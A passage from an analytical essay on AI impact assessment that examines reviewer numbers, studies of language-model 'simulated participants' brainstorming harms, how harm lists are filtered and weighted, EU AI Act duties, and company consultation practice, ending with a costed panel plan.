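Barnett and Diakopoulos conclude that five reviewers may be enough for a robust evaluation, though they acknowledge that more reviewers could still add a few impacts. The fifth reviewer adds almost one topic, which seems like a reason to ask a sixth. In a small check on tools with more than five ratings, most kinds of topic leveled off at five, but types of impact, such as financial costs, didn't.

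Not all of the 21 topics are harms, either. Three record only whether the reviewer felt positive, neutral or negative about the tool, and others record the tool's subject. In an explanation filed under "environment", one reviewer wrote that knowing the level of air pollution could only do good. For a tool that estimated the economic effects of climate change, five reviewers produced eight topics, including "positive", "neutral" and "environment". The reviewers also raised bias and privacy, which a developer could act on.

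Reviewers sometimes named consequences well beyond a tool's purpose. For a tool that picked out factories for inspection, some pointed out that workers could lose their jobs, health insurance and peace of mind if a factory was closed unnecessarily. But the topics included no clear equivalent of some concerns that ethicists had listed, such as who should answer for an algorithm's mistakes. Barnett and Diakopoulos note that they hadn't asked about that.

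They attribute the growing list to the crowd's cognitive diversity, but concede that it might be "just cognitive volume". The published topic frequencies support that doubt. If reviewers were interchangeable, each as likely to raise a given topic as the crowd was on average, groups of one to five would find about 3.0, 5.2, 6.9, 8.2 and 9.2 topics. That is slightly more than the real reviewers found, probably because people reviewing the same tool tend to mention the same things. In any group whose members give partly overlapping answers, the number of topics rises and then levels off as members are added, whether or not they think differently.

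Barnett and Diakopoulos didn't compare stakeholder groups. To learn whether a wider range of stakeholders adds anything, researchers would need to compare a curve for five reviewers in the same position with one for five reviewers in different positions, all assessing the same tools.

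## Can simulated participants replace a broad panel?

Comparing stakeholder positions properly takes hundreds of people, which few assessors can afford. Some researchers have tried a cheaper alternative, simulated participants, which are language models instructed to answer as a given kind of person would. A firm could run a thousand of them overnight, but they could replace real listeners, reporters and regulators only if their answers included the harms those people would name.

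### Giving a model a role

The simplest way to simulate a participant is to assign the model a role in the prompt. For example, an assessor describes the AI podcast, tells the model that it is a regulator, and asks what could go wrong. To simulate a larger panel, the assessor repeats this with other roles and can let the simulated participants read one another's answers.

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) started with five roles: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. They asked the model, in each role, to name other people who affect a companion chatbot or are affected by it. They then merged nearly identical roles and asked again, which led to less obvious roles such as parents and clinical pharmacists. Each simulated participant, or agent, read the risks listed by the agents linked to it before adding its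 own.

Fröhling and colleagues gave each of their six agents a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They didn't assign the agents roles such as developer or consumer, so the study can't show whether a model can imitate people in those roles.

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had a single model play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. They instructed the experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required a consensus on every item. Readers can check how the model arrived at each judgement in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, but the transcripts can't show whether five real experts would have agreed, or what they would have disagreed about.

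Agents often repeat one another, so Fröhling and colleagues had a model compare their lists and remove items with "exactly the same meaning". In one run, this cut 27 risks to 25. This strict rule leaves near-duplicates. For example, the final list for an AI toy has separate entries for declining critical thinking, underdeveloped analytical skills and poor critical reasoning, which a human coder might well have counted as one harm.

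Earlier tools were simpler. AHA!, from 2023, generated examples of harms for an assessor to consider, and ExploreGen followed in 2024. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight such tools and found that all helped individual practitioners but none supported team discussion.

### Six agents and six people

Fröhling and colleagues compared agents with people in the most detail. They chose four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app" for arranging assisted dying. For each use, they ran the six agents through a Futures Wheel 30 times, using the language model GPT-4.1 mini. Runs produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the use. After the model set aside the benefits and merged duplicates, 27 to 47 risks remained.

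The researchers also recruited 42 experts and 42 lay people in the United States, who filled in Futures Wheels individually. The experts included teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app. Of the 84 participants, 48 worked unaided. The other 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions, but none of them assessed the companion chatbot. Each combination of group, use and condition had only six people.

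Next, 290 specialists rated the risks without knowing their source. Of these, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the people's. Seven senior experts rated both. The main question was whether a risk was "systemic", meaning roughly that it could affect international markets or society as a whole and spread at scale. The table shows how many risks in each list the researchers counted as systemic.

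| Source | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 27 of 27 (100%) | 31 of 32 (97%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| Experts alone | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Lay people alone | 6 of 14 (43%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Experts with AI help | 8 of 23 (35%) | 8 of 33 (24%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Lay people with AI help | 4 of 13 (31%) | 8 of 33 (24%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |

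For the companion chatbot, 21 of the agents' 25 risks (84%) counted as systemic. Together with the first row, that makes 103 systemic risks out of 110, which is why Fröhling and colleagues sometimes give the number of agent risks as 103 and sometimes as 110.

Other discrepancies are harder to resolve. The researchers print 43% beside the lay people's unaided griefbot risks, although 4 of 18 is 22%. They also give 43% in the text but 24% in the figure for both groups' griefbot risks with AI help. The numbers of unaided risks from experts and from lay people also differ between the appendix lists and the figure.

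The specialists' individual ratings show a much smaller gap. They called the agents' risks systemic in 78% to 86% of ratings, depending on the use, compared with 52% to 68% for the risks that people named unaided. The gap is possibly smaller because the specialists rated only 89 human risks. The table lists 243 and classes 88 of them as systemic, so the specialists may have seen mostly risks already classed as systemic. If so, their ratings understate the gap.

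The ratings also contradict some of the researchers' conclusions. Fröhling and colleagues write that the risks people identified scored low on novelty but were judged more severe than those the agents identified. In the appendix, novelty scores are similar for both sources, and the agents' risks are rated slightly more severe for all three uses.

Even with these problems, the agents clearly produced more systemic risks. The difference between experts and lay people is much less clear. Across the three uses, 38% of the risks each group named unaided were systemic (13 of 34 for experts and 20 of 52 for lay people). With AI help, experts named 36 systemic risks, while lay people named 19, almost the same number as without it. Different people took part in each condition, so six unusually imaginative nurses and doctors could account for much of the experts' increase.

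### Is "systemic" a fair yardstick?

The agents had an advantage on this measure. In the last round, they were instructed to list systemic consequences and were given a definition very close to the one the specialists later used. The agents also had to state each consequence as a certainty and add the "significant impact" that would follow. A model follows such instructions closely, so the agents' lists are full of words like "globally", "widespread" and "at scale".

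The wording can make the same harm look more or less systemic. One risk the agents identified for the toy was widespread social isolation among children, which reduces social cohesion. A lay participant wrote that a child could lose friends who see the child playing with the AI more than with them. The agents' version describes a larger problem, but the lay version explains how it might start and would be more useful to a toy designer.

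An impact assessment also has to cover harms that never become systemic. "Possible unresolved grief", another lay entry, matters to a griefbot's users even if it doesn't affect international markets. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of systemic risk, which comes from European rules on general-purpose AI models, may have narrowed the raters' perspective. They suggest also considering a harm's scope and reversibility, which bereaved users could help judge.

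The risks people identified unaided scored better than the agents' on some of the other ratings. Specialists thought they would need to learn less to understand them, by 0.7 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. They also rated the unaided risks for the toy and the death app as more specific to those products, by more than half a point. But they rated the agents' griefbot risks as more useful for policy (4.03 against 3.16). For example, the agents raised fraud with AI avatars, which nobody working unaided had named.

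### What people added

Fröhling and colleagues describe the lay people's concerns as more emotional and personal than the agents'. The griefbot list fits this description, with entries such as "I would be more emotionally stunted" and "A lot of people could die". Most of the lay entries on the death app list, however, concern lawsuits, delays and the company's reputation. The researchers' examples of lay people's personal fears also include a quotation about someone using the app against unwilling individuals, but the appendix lists it as an expert's.

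The seven senior experts reviewed the agents' risks for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and judged about three-quarters systemic. They rejected others as too vague, too generic or not plausibly caused by the product. One expert dismissed a risk of data breaches because breaches "happen all the time" with any AI.

They then added 19 risks of their own, including:

- A child tells only the toy about abuse, so the school and the police never find out.
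- Children grieve when a company discontinues a toy they have become attached to.
- Someone uses sensitive data from a griefbot for blackmail.
- Local authorities use the death app to put pressure on vulnerable people.
- Discarded toys add to electronic waste.

The last of these filled a gap, because none of the agents' 110 risks was classified as environmental. Stronger models might not have helped. When the researchers tried GPT-5, it produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but still almost no environmental ones.

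Fröhling and colleagues attribute the 19 additions to lived experience. That claim seems too strong, because four of the seven "leaders" were PhD candidates, and most of the group studied the subject professionally. Their additions are better evidence for the value of professional knowledge than for that of lived experience. The experts were also asked what the list lacked, so they were bound to add something. Asking a second set of agents to fill the gaps would have made the comparison fairer, but the researchers didn't do this.

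### Teams that started from an agents' list

Zhou and colleagues tested a more modest use of agents, which is to give people a list of risks to start from. They divided 40 regular chatbot users into 11 teams and had each team fill in a Futures Wheel about a companion chatbot. Five teams first read a report listing risks that AI practitioners had named in workshops. The other six first read a report with the same number of risks from the simulated stakeholders.

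| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from agents' risks |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second-order | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third-order | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole difference came from the later rounds. Teams that started from the agents' list named more risks in almost every category, but slightly fewer about privacy and security (1.0 versus 1.5).

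The result is fragile because there were only six teams. Two teams with about 32 risks each could have produced the entire gap if the other four had matched the average for the practitioners' list. The researchers also didn't compare the quality of the risks, only their number and type.

The wording of the two reports could also have mattered. The practitioners' report included phrases such as "parasocial relationships created by faking 'careness'" and "anthropomorphization". The agents' report was plainer, with entries such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly", which make it easy for a team to ask what happens next. Rewriting both reports in the same style would show whether the agents' ideas or their wording had helped. Adding a group of teams with no report would show whether either report was better than none.

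### How closely do simulated groups match real ones?

Zhou and colleagues also directly compared harm lists from people and simulations, which few studies have done. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners had named 244 risks of a companion chatbot. The researchers looked for these risks among those generated by all the versions of their system and by two simpler methods, and found matches for only 108 (44%).

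The 44% figure needs a benchmark, because people don't reproduce one another's lists either. A new workshop might also match only 44%. The researchers could test this by comparing each of the eight workshops with the other seven.

The study gives less support to the claim that agents find risks that people miss. Zhou and colleagues report that their best network scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.32 for a single model asked to answer as an expert. But they based these scores on the matched risks, which practitioners had also named. The agent playing a parent received the highest novelty score for warning that people could rely too heavily on the chatbot, though the researchers acknowledge that earlier literature had documented this risk.

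Most other tests compare survey answers or behaviour in experiments. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", which are simulated participants built from detailed data about particular people. On average, the twins' answers correlated at about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between individuals. The twins also varied less than the people. In another comparison, covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, models reproduced most demographic patterns but only about half of the cultural ones.

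Too little variation in answers is a serious problem when listing harms. If 2% of podcast listeners would name a certain harm, a panel of 150 real listeners has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A model that gives the typical listener's answer every time could miss the harm even in 10,000 runs. Fröhling and colleagues found that the number of new risks began to level off after about 20 runs, or 120 agents, so running more copies of the same model soon adds few new risks.

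Models can also get the differences between groups wrong. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a test in which researchers gave several models the same description of a study. The researchers expected the wording of a choice to affect economists less than lay people, but only one model reproduced this difference. An organiser who used one of the other models could wrongly conclude that inviting both groups was unnecessary.

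Performance also depends on the task. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models reliably simulated some stages of people's reasoning about healthcare but systematically deviated from people on consequential decisions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found that even the leading models of the time had limited ability.

Simulation looks more promising for rating harms than for naming them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a model that researchers adjusted to match lay people's ratings of 234 harm scenarios. They found no major differences between demographic groups' ratings, and the model didn't match any one group better than the others. The researchers could check the model against real ratings, but an organiser who simulates an absent group to find out what it would say has no comparable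 data to check the answers against.

### Missing voices

Supporters of simulation can reply that real panels also leave people out. *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research* notes that available, articulate people from majority groups often dominate patient panels, while marginalised people are absent. It introduces Panelyze, a tool that simulates a range of personas, and claims that these personas can provide "lived experience" insights.

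Simulated participants are a doubtful remedy for the problems with real panels. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites research showing that models misrepresent identity groups and understate the differences within them. Groups that are rarely on panels may also have written less of the text that models learn from. If so, simulations would be least accurate for the people an organiser can't recruit, and the organiser would have no way to notice the mistakes.

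A model also can't supply an experience that nobody has recorded. It can predict that a misquoted source will be angry, because many people have written about being misquoted, but it can't reveal that a new podcast cut off a particular source's correction last Tuesday if nobody has written about it. A model with web access might find the source's complaint online, but that account comes from the source rather than the simulation. Fröhling and colleagues concede a similar limit when they describe the risks their agents identify as recombinations of what people have already anticipated.

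Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, who work in patient involvement, worry in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (2026) that AI output could eclipse the contributions of people with lived experience. They point out that staff in Britain's National Health Service are overstretched and budgets are being cut. A hospital might therefore choose a simulated panel because it is cheap, even if everyone agrees that real patients would be better. The patients would also lose their say in the decision, however accurate the simulation was.

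### Agents as a prompt

Neither Fröhling and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues propose replacing people. Fröhling and colleagues want agents to broaden the list of risks and people to judge it and add context. Zhou and colleagues warn organisations not to give auditors or regulators simulated output in place of evidence from real stakeholders. They suggest using it before a workshop, partly to decide whom to invite. For instance, if a simulated pharmacist raises a serious risk of misread medication instructions, the organiser has a reason to find a real one.

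This is a better use of agents, because a team loses only the time it takes to reject a poor suggestion. But the agents' suggestions can narrow people's thinking. Fröhling and colleagues worry that the agents' managerial language could steer attention towards regulation and away from everyday experience.

Govers and colleagues tested AI help in ten workshops with 54 people. It improved the assessment of a companion chatbot but helped little with a system that allocates donor kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. Participants used the AI less when generating ideas than when grouping them and choosing remedies. The researchers recommend that AI offer only hints during early idea generation, and only when a team is stuck.

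That advice conflicts with giving teams a full list at the start, as Zhou and colleagues did. An organiser could instead ask participants to write down the harms they foresee before showing them the agents' list. The teams might then reach fewer third-order consequences, but the organiser would know which harms the participants had thought of themselves.

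## Does a broader panel make an impact assessment better in practice?

A publisher might ask listeners, reporters and engineers to assess an AI podcast in order to find harms that the product team would miss, to judge more accurately how much each harm matters, or to give the people affected a say in what happens. A panel can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, ten listeners might add a dozen harms to a list that the product team then ignores. A panel that identifies no new harms might still persuade the publisher to drop the product.

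Official guidance tends to promise several benefits from participation. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 governments, international bodies and civil society groups. They found that 26 organisations wanted participation to rebalance power over decisions, and 22 expected it to help anticipate risks. At least 19 must therefore have given both reasons, but each benefit needs its own evidence.

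| Possible benefit | What would support it | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Finding more harms | A mixed panel names relevant harms that an equally large uniform panel misses | Participants feel that someone listened to them |
| Weighing harms better | The panel's ratings come closer to what later happens, or to how the people harmed describe it | The panel's list is longer |
| Giving affected people a say | The organisation changes its plans because of what participants told it | The panel's forecasts are accurate |

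Most research on broad panels concerns the first row. Surveys show that AI experts and the public rate some harms differently, but that doesn't mean combining their ratings is more accurate than using either group's alone.

### Did the harms foreseen in 2023 happen?

A panel that finds more harms may not improve the assessment, so it matters whether the extra harms are real. Participants in the 2023 news study set their stories in 2028. It is too early to count the harms they described that won't occur, but some have already occurred.

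Errors in AI-generated news are well documented. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%.

The evidence for lost publisher income is less direct. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of the Google searches that produced an AI summary, compared with 15% of other searches. Fewer visits should mean less advertising revenue, but Pew didn't measure revenue. Google may also show summaries for questions that lead to fewer clicks anyway.

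Studies of AI's effect on jobs have reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 occupations in Denmark, including journalism, and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. The Danish data end in 2024, so the study can't rule out later losses.

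Deepfakes have also appeared in elections. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential vote, a fabricated video in the style of the broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. As in some of the 2023 stories, someone tried to mislead voters, but Connolly still won by a wide margin.

These hits provide little support for broad panels. Consumers, creators and developers all wrote about errors, job loss and misinformation, so any one group would have identified those harms. The researchers' briefing had also warned all the participants about inaccuracy. Lost revenue is slightly better evidence, because consumers and creators named it and developers didn't, but an assessor could probably have learned about it by asking a publisher.

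An entry such as "errors" is also hard to prove wrong. The published list has fifty harms with no dates or thresholds, and some of the worries on a long enough list of vague ones will always come true.

A fairer test would focus on the 20 harms that only one group named. In 2028, judges could decide which harms had occurred, using definitions written in advance and without knowing which group had named each one. If the harms named by only one group had occurred about as often as the shared ones, that would suggest the extra entries were worth having. If hardly any had, most were probably noise, although a few might have been prevented because someone acted on the warning.

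An entry's usefulness depends on whether it changes what the publisher should do, as well as on whether the harm occurs. "Invented quotes" and "misattributed quotes" could both occur, but if a human check before release would catch both, the second entry calls for no new safeguard. An unlikely harm that does call for one may be more useful to list.

### Matching a new product to past incidents

An assessor can't wait until 2028 to find out which of a panel's worries were sensible, but can look for similar cases. For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a tool that matches new AI products to recorded incidents. It draws on 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt and 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies.

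The language model GPT-4o first labels each product and incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A ranking model then combines the matching features with the similarity between the product's and the incident's descriptions, and returns the five most relevant incidents. For a digital wallet, for instance, it returned a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The products are different, but both hold sensitive information.

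Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens's suggestions with those of a simpler system that matched only the text. GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens suggestion in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). On 150 products from a later period, the figure was 85.3%, so the advantage didn't depend on the original collection.

GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also produced the relevance ratings that trained the ranking model, so RiskLens may partly have been trained to produce output that GPT-4o rates highly. The researchers checked 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. One researcher made the judgements and another verified them, so these weren't two independent readings.

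Twenty-one people with AI experience then used the tool to assess a product of their choice. Afterwards, they rated their assessment plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. But the study had no control group and no independent ratings of the plans. People who spend an hour or more improving a plan will probably think it has improved, whatever tool they use.

The participants' objections may be more informative than their ratings. One pointed out that a privacy incident might not apply to a company that had already obtained informed consent. Others asked about local law, vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 new features and retrained the model. GPT-4o then chose the model's suggestions in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. Tang and colleagues had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect the same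 comments, so part of the increase may come from the new criteria rather than better suggestions. The comments still show that participants can contribute to an assessment by explaining when a known harm is relevant, even if they don't name a new one.

Incident collections would be most useful to a broad panel for checking unusual entries. If a single listener names a harm that sounds far-fetched, a recorded case is a good reason to keep it. Finding no case is a poor reason to remove it, because incident collections depend on public reports and so leave out harms that the victims never notice. Requiring a past incident for every entry would also exclude harms that come from whatever is new about the product.

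### Who shortens the list?

A large panel names more harms than any team can act on, so assessors typically remove the implausible ones and rank the rest by likelihood and severity. This process can screen out the harms that a broader panel added, even if every participant did an excellent job.

The 2023 news harms went through such a filter. To choose ten for a later study of remedies, the researchers behind *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* used ratings of stories that GPT-4 had written about the harms. Each harm's score was a weighted average:

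**score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × plausibility + 0.2 × magnitude + 0.2 × effect on vulnerable groups**

One of the researchers, an expert in policy and regulation, then replaced three of the ten highest-scoring harms with others from the top twenty that seemed more open to policy intervention. The researcher removed changing job roles, clickbait and opinion monopoly, and added bias, a lack of fact-checking and over-reliance on AI.

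According to the table in the original news study, only consumers named changing job roles and opinion monopoly. None of the 11 harms that only consumers named was in the final ten. The only harm in the final ten that came from a single group was loss of control, which developers named. The replacements were reasonable for a study of policy remedies, and the researchers reported them openly. But someone who saw only the final ten might conclude that consumers had contributed nothing of their own.

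The weights can also change which risk ranks higher. Suppose misquotation puts a few crime witnesses in danger, and raters give it 5 for severity, 3 for plausibility, 1 for magnitude and 5 for its effect on vulnerable groups. Sensational headlines reach everyone and get 3, 5, 5 and 2 on the same criteria. Misquotation ranks higher with the weights above, by 3.8 to 3.6, but lower with equal weights, by 3.5 to 3.75.

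Averaging across people can hide a minority's harm even before any weights apply. If one rater in twenty has been a witness and rates the severity of misquotation at 5, while everyone else rates it at 2, the average is 2.15. A cut-off of 3 would drop the harm from the assessment, although the only people who know what it is like gave it the highest possible score. Publishing each group's average beside the overall one would show the disagreement.

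Some methods avoid part of this problem. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers, though it isn't official guidance. Its method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). A serious threat to privacy therefore can't be averaged away because the system is harmless to free expression, but an assessor could still miss the threat by considering only the typical person's privacy.

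A simple safeguard is to let the people who named a harm challenge its removal from the assessment. The assessor should have to give them a reason for removing it, but participants shouldn't have a veto, since they can be wrong about which harms are plausible.

### Do speculative harms distract from present ones?

Some critics think assessors should filter risks much more strictly. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethical debates about nanotechnology for starting with a mere possibility ("if we could enhance the brain") and moving to a consequence that seems to need attention now ("then we must decide who gets the enhancement"). By then, people have forgotten that the possibility might never come true. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, which people waste on imagined futures while present problems go unexamined.

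If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving and would then have a 50% chance of causing some harm, the harm has a 5% chance of happening. People who discuss only the second step will treat the harm as ten times more likely than it is. A Futures Wheel makes this mistake easy because its chains have three or more steps.

Roache (2008) argued in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. On this view, ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, which needn't be what is current or most likely. For example, a 5% chance of many deaths can deserve more attention than an annoyance that is certain to happen.

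Kieslich and colleagues offer a different defence. They see anticipation as choosing between more and less desirable futures, which means working out who could bring each one about. A story can help with that choice even if nobody can say how likely it is.

Both replies seem right, but neither solves the problem of limited time. A team that spends an afternoon on a remote harm has less time for complaints about the current version. Nordmann's objection is strongest against panels asked to imagine distant technologies. It has less force against a panel on AI in the news, where harms that people imagined in 2023 appeared within about two years.

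Broad participation could help with Nordmann's problem. A reporter whom an AI tool recently misquoted will probably mention that before speculating about risks that are years away. Organisers can encourage this by asking participants what has already gone wrong before asking about future risks.

### What the rules require

European law gives providers considerable freedom to use narrow panels. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The loss of a reporter's job probably falls outside it, because no change to the software would stop a publisher from cutting staff. A news podcast is also very unlikely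 to count as high-risk.

The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, lists public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what could happen to those people's rights, and what they will do if it happens, then notify the authorities. The recital says that they "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, so a bank could assess a credit-scoring system without speaking to any borrowers.

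None of these duties applies yet. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason it gives is that technical standards are late. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that by October 2026 only one of the standards that give companies a legal presumption of compliance had appeared, and it covers quality management.

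The amendments also let organisations fill in parts of a rights assessment by referring to an earlier data protection assessment. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may not cover every relevant question. For example, an assessment of how a bank handles personal data may not cover how a refused borrower could appeal. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis from a network of digital rights groups, condemns the whole package as a rollback of safeguards.

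The questionnaire that organisations will fill in could matter more than the recital, because it determines what they have to write down. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template for it, and the European Commission has invited comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, considers stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments and had asked for a public consultation on the template. *Proposing PaFRIA* goes further and sets out a participatory process for organisations to follow.

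The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method gives participation a bigger role by making stakeholder engagement one of its four main elements, alongside risk analysis, impact assessment and a plan for remedies. ISO/IEC 42005 also directs attention to affected people, but both are voluntary. Companies can find detailed advice on how to consult the public, but they can usually comply with the law without doing so.

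The words "reasonably foreseeable" might discourage companies from consulting a broader panel. Once a panel member has named a harm in writing, the company can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Kieslich and colleagues urge the technology industry to accept responsibility for impacts beyond those already known, but a cautious legal department could see that added responsibility as a reason to keep the panel small.

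### What companies do

Company practice differs greatly from the guidance. Kallina and colleagues analysed documents, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

| Outside group | Practitioners who said the system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

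Fifty-eight percent of practitioners involved typical users. They were not significantly more or less likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. Their reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. The most common was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and only 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected.

Companies also tend to involve outsiders late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), which happen after the main decisions have been made. None of the interviewees had worked with intended users or other affected people to choose a system's purpose. A listener who tests a finished podcast app can report a confusing button, but is probably too late to influence whether the podcast gets made.

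Finding a risk didn't guarantee a response, either. One interviewee had identified serious risks for a vulnerable group, and management was willing to act "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Eight of the ten interviewees described possible conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders wanted.

The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 participants came from the survey platform Prolific, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. They could easily make the companies look better than they are, because the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement and probably attracted people who already cared about it.

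The survey suggests that many companies know little about the harms they are missing, because they rarely ask the people who could identify them. The researchers didn't compare any panels, so the survey doesn't show that broader ones would have found more harms.

### Consultation without influence

Companies seldom consult people, but some researchers worry more that the consultation they do carry out may have little influence. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism if citizens had no assurance that anyone would act on their views. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles that found most projects involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives.

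Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label data or correct a model's mistakes already participate in AI, often without pay or recognition. A short consultation can also exploit people by taking their knowledge and giving little back. Participation as justice requires a long relationship in which participants gain some power. Sloane and colleagues called it "participation-washing" when a company uses participation mainly to make a product look acceptable.

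*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) likewise warned that companies can co-opt participation. One of its more hopeful cases was Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings from speakers of the language to build speech tools and kept control of the data when outside companies wanted it. The community could refuse, which a panel of survey participants usually can't do.

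These criticisms concern the third benefit, a say in the decision. They don't show that panels without power are bad at finding harms. Participants in the 2023 news study produced a long list of harms even though they had no power over a product. A company could honestly run such an exercise as research, pay people properly and tell them that it promises nothing more. The exercise becomes misleading if the company later announces that the public helped to shape the product.

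The benefits may become harder to separate over time. Reporters who have seen a publisher ignore two rounds of objections have little reason to write careful answers in the third, so denying people influence may eventually shorten the list of harms as well. This is a plausible guess, but testing it would require following the same participants for years.

### The costs

Payments to participants are the most visible cost. In the news study, 156 stories at £11 each came to £1,716 before bonuses. If a researcher on £30 an hour needed 20 minutes to read and code each of the 119 stories the study kept, analysis would cost another £1,190, and a second reader would double that.

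Involving groups that companies rarely consult takes more effort. Kieslich and colleagues advise organisers to build trust with marginalised communities, learn their history and include researchers from different cultural backgrounds. An organiser can't do this properly with six weeks and an online survey. Even with this effort, some communities may decline, possibly for good reasons.

In Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), most of the eight British civil servants and participation specialists interviewed described a culture of risk aversion, in which officials feared exposing their work to public and media scrutiny. They also thought budgets reflected how much senior leaders valued participation. The report recommends independent evaluations to find out which methods work best, so even supporters of public engagement don't consider that question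 settled.

Spending on participation may also leave less money to fix the problems it identifies. A publisher would be better off identifying fewer risks than spending its whole budget on learning about invented quotes and having no money left for an editor to check the scripts.

### A plan for £6,000

Suppose an assessor has £6,000 to examine an AI news podcast before its release. Developers and product managers are already on the team. Each additional participant costs £80, which covers an hour's pay, recruitment and the time to read their answers. All prices here are invented.

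| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The team's own list, plus a search for similar incidents | £600 |
| 10 people whom journalists have quoted | £800 |
| 10 reporters and editors | £800 |
| 10 listeners, including some who rely on audio for their news | £800 |
| Up to three further groups of five | £1,200 |
| A second session in which the first 30 participants rate harms and challenge removals | £600 |
| Replying to participants, publishing the results and testing one or two remedies | £1,200 |

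The team lists the risks it sees before consulting outsiders, so that the assessor can later tell which ones the outsiders added. The first places on the panel go to people who are not represented on the team, could suffer harm that is hard to undo, and have few other ways to object. Quoted sources therefore come before listeners, who can stop listening. For the same reason, a bank assessing a credit-scoring system might start with refused applicants.

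Each participant works alone and lists as many harms as possible for several randomly assigned situations, before seeing other people's lists or suggestions from AI agents.

After the first 30 people, the assessor counts the plausible harms supplied by each position that would need a remedy the team hadn't planned. The next five people come from the position that supplied the most. If they add no more such harms, the following five come from a new position, such as people who avoid AI. If that group adds none either, the assessor stops and spends the last £400 on remedies. An accumulation curve would help show whether the list of harms was still growing.

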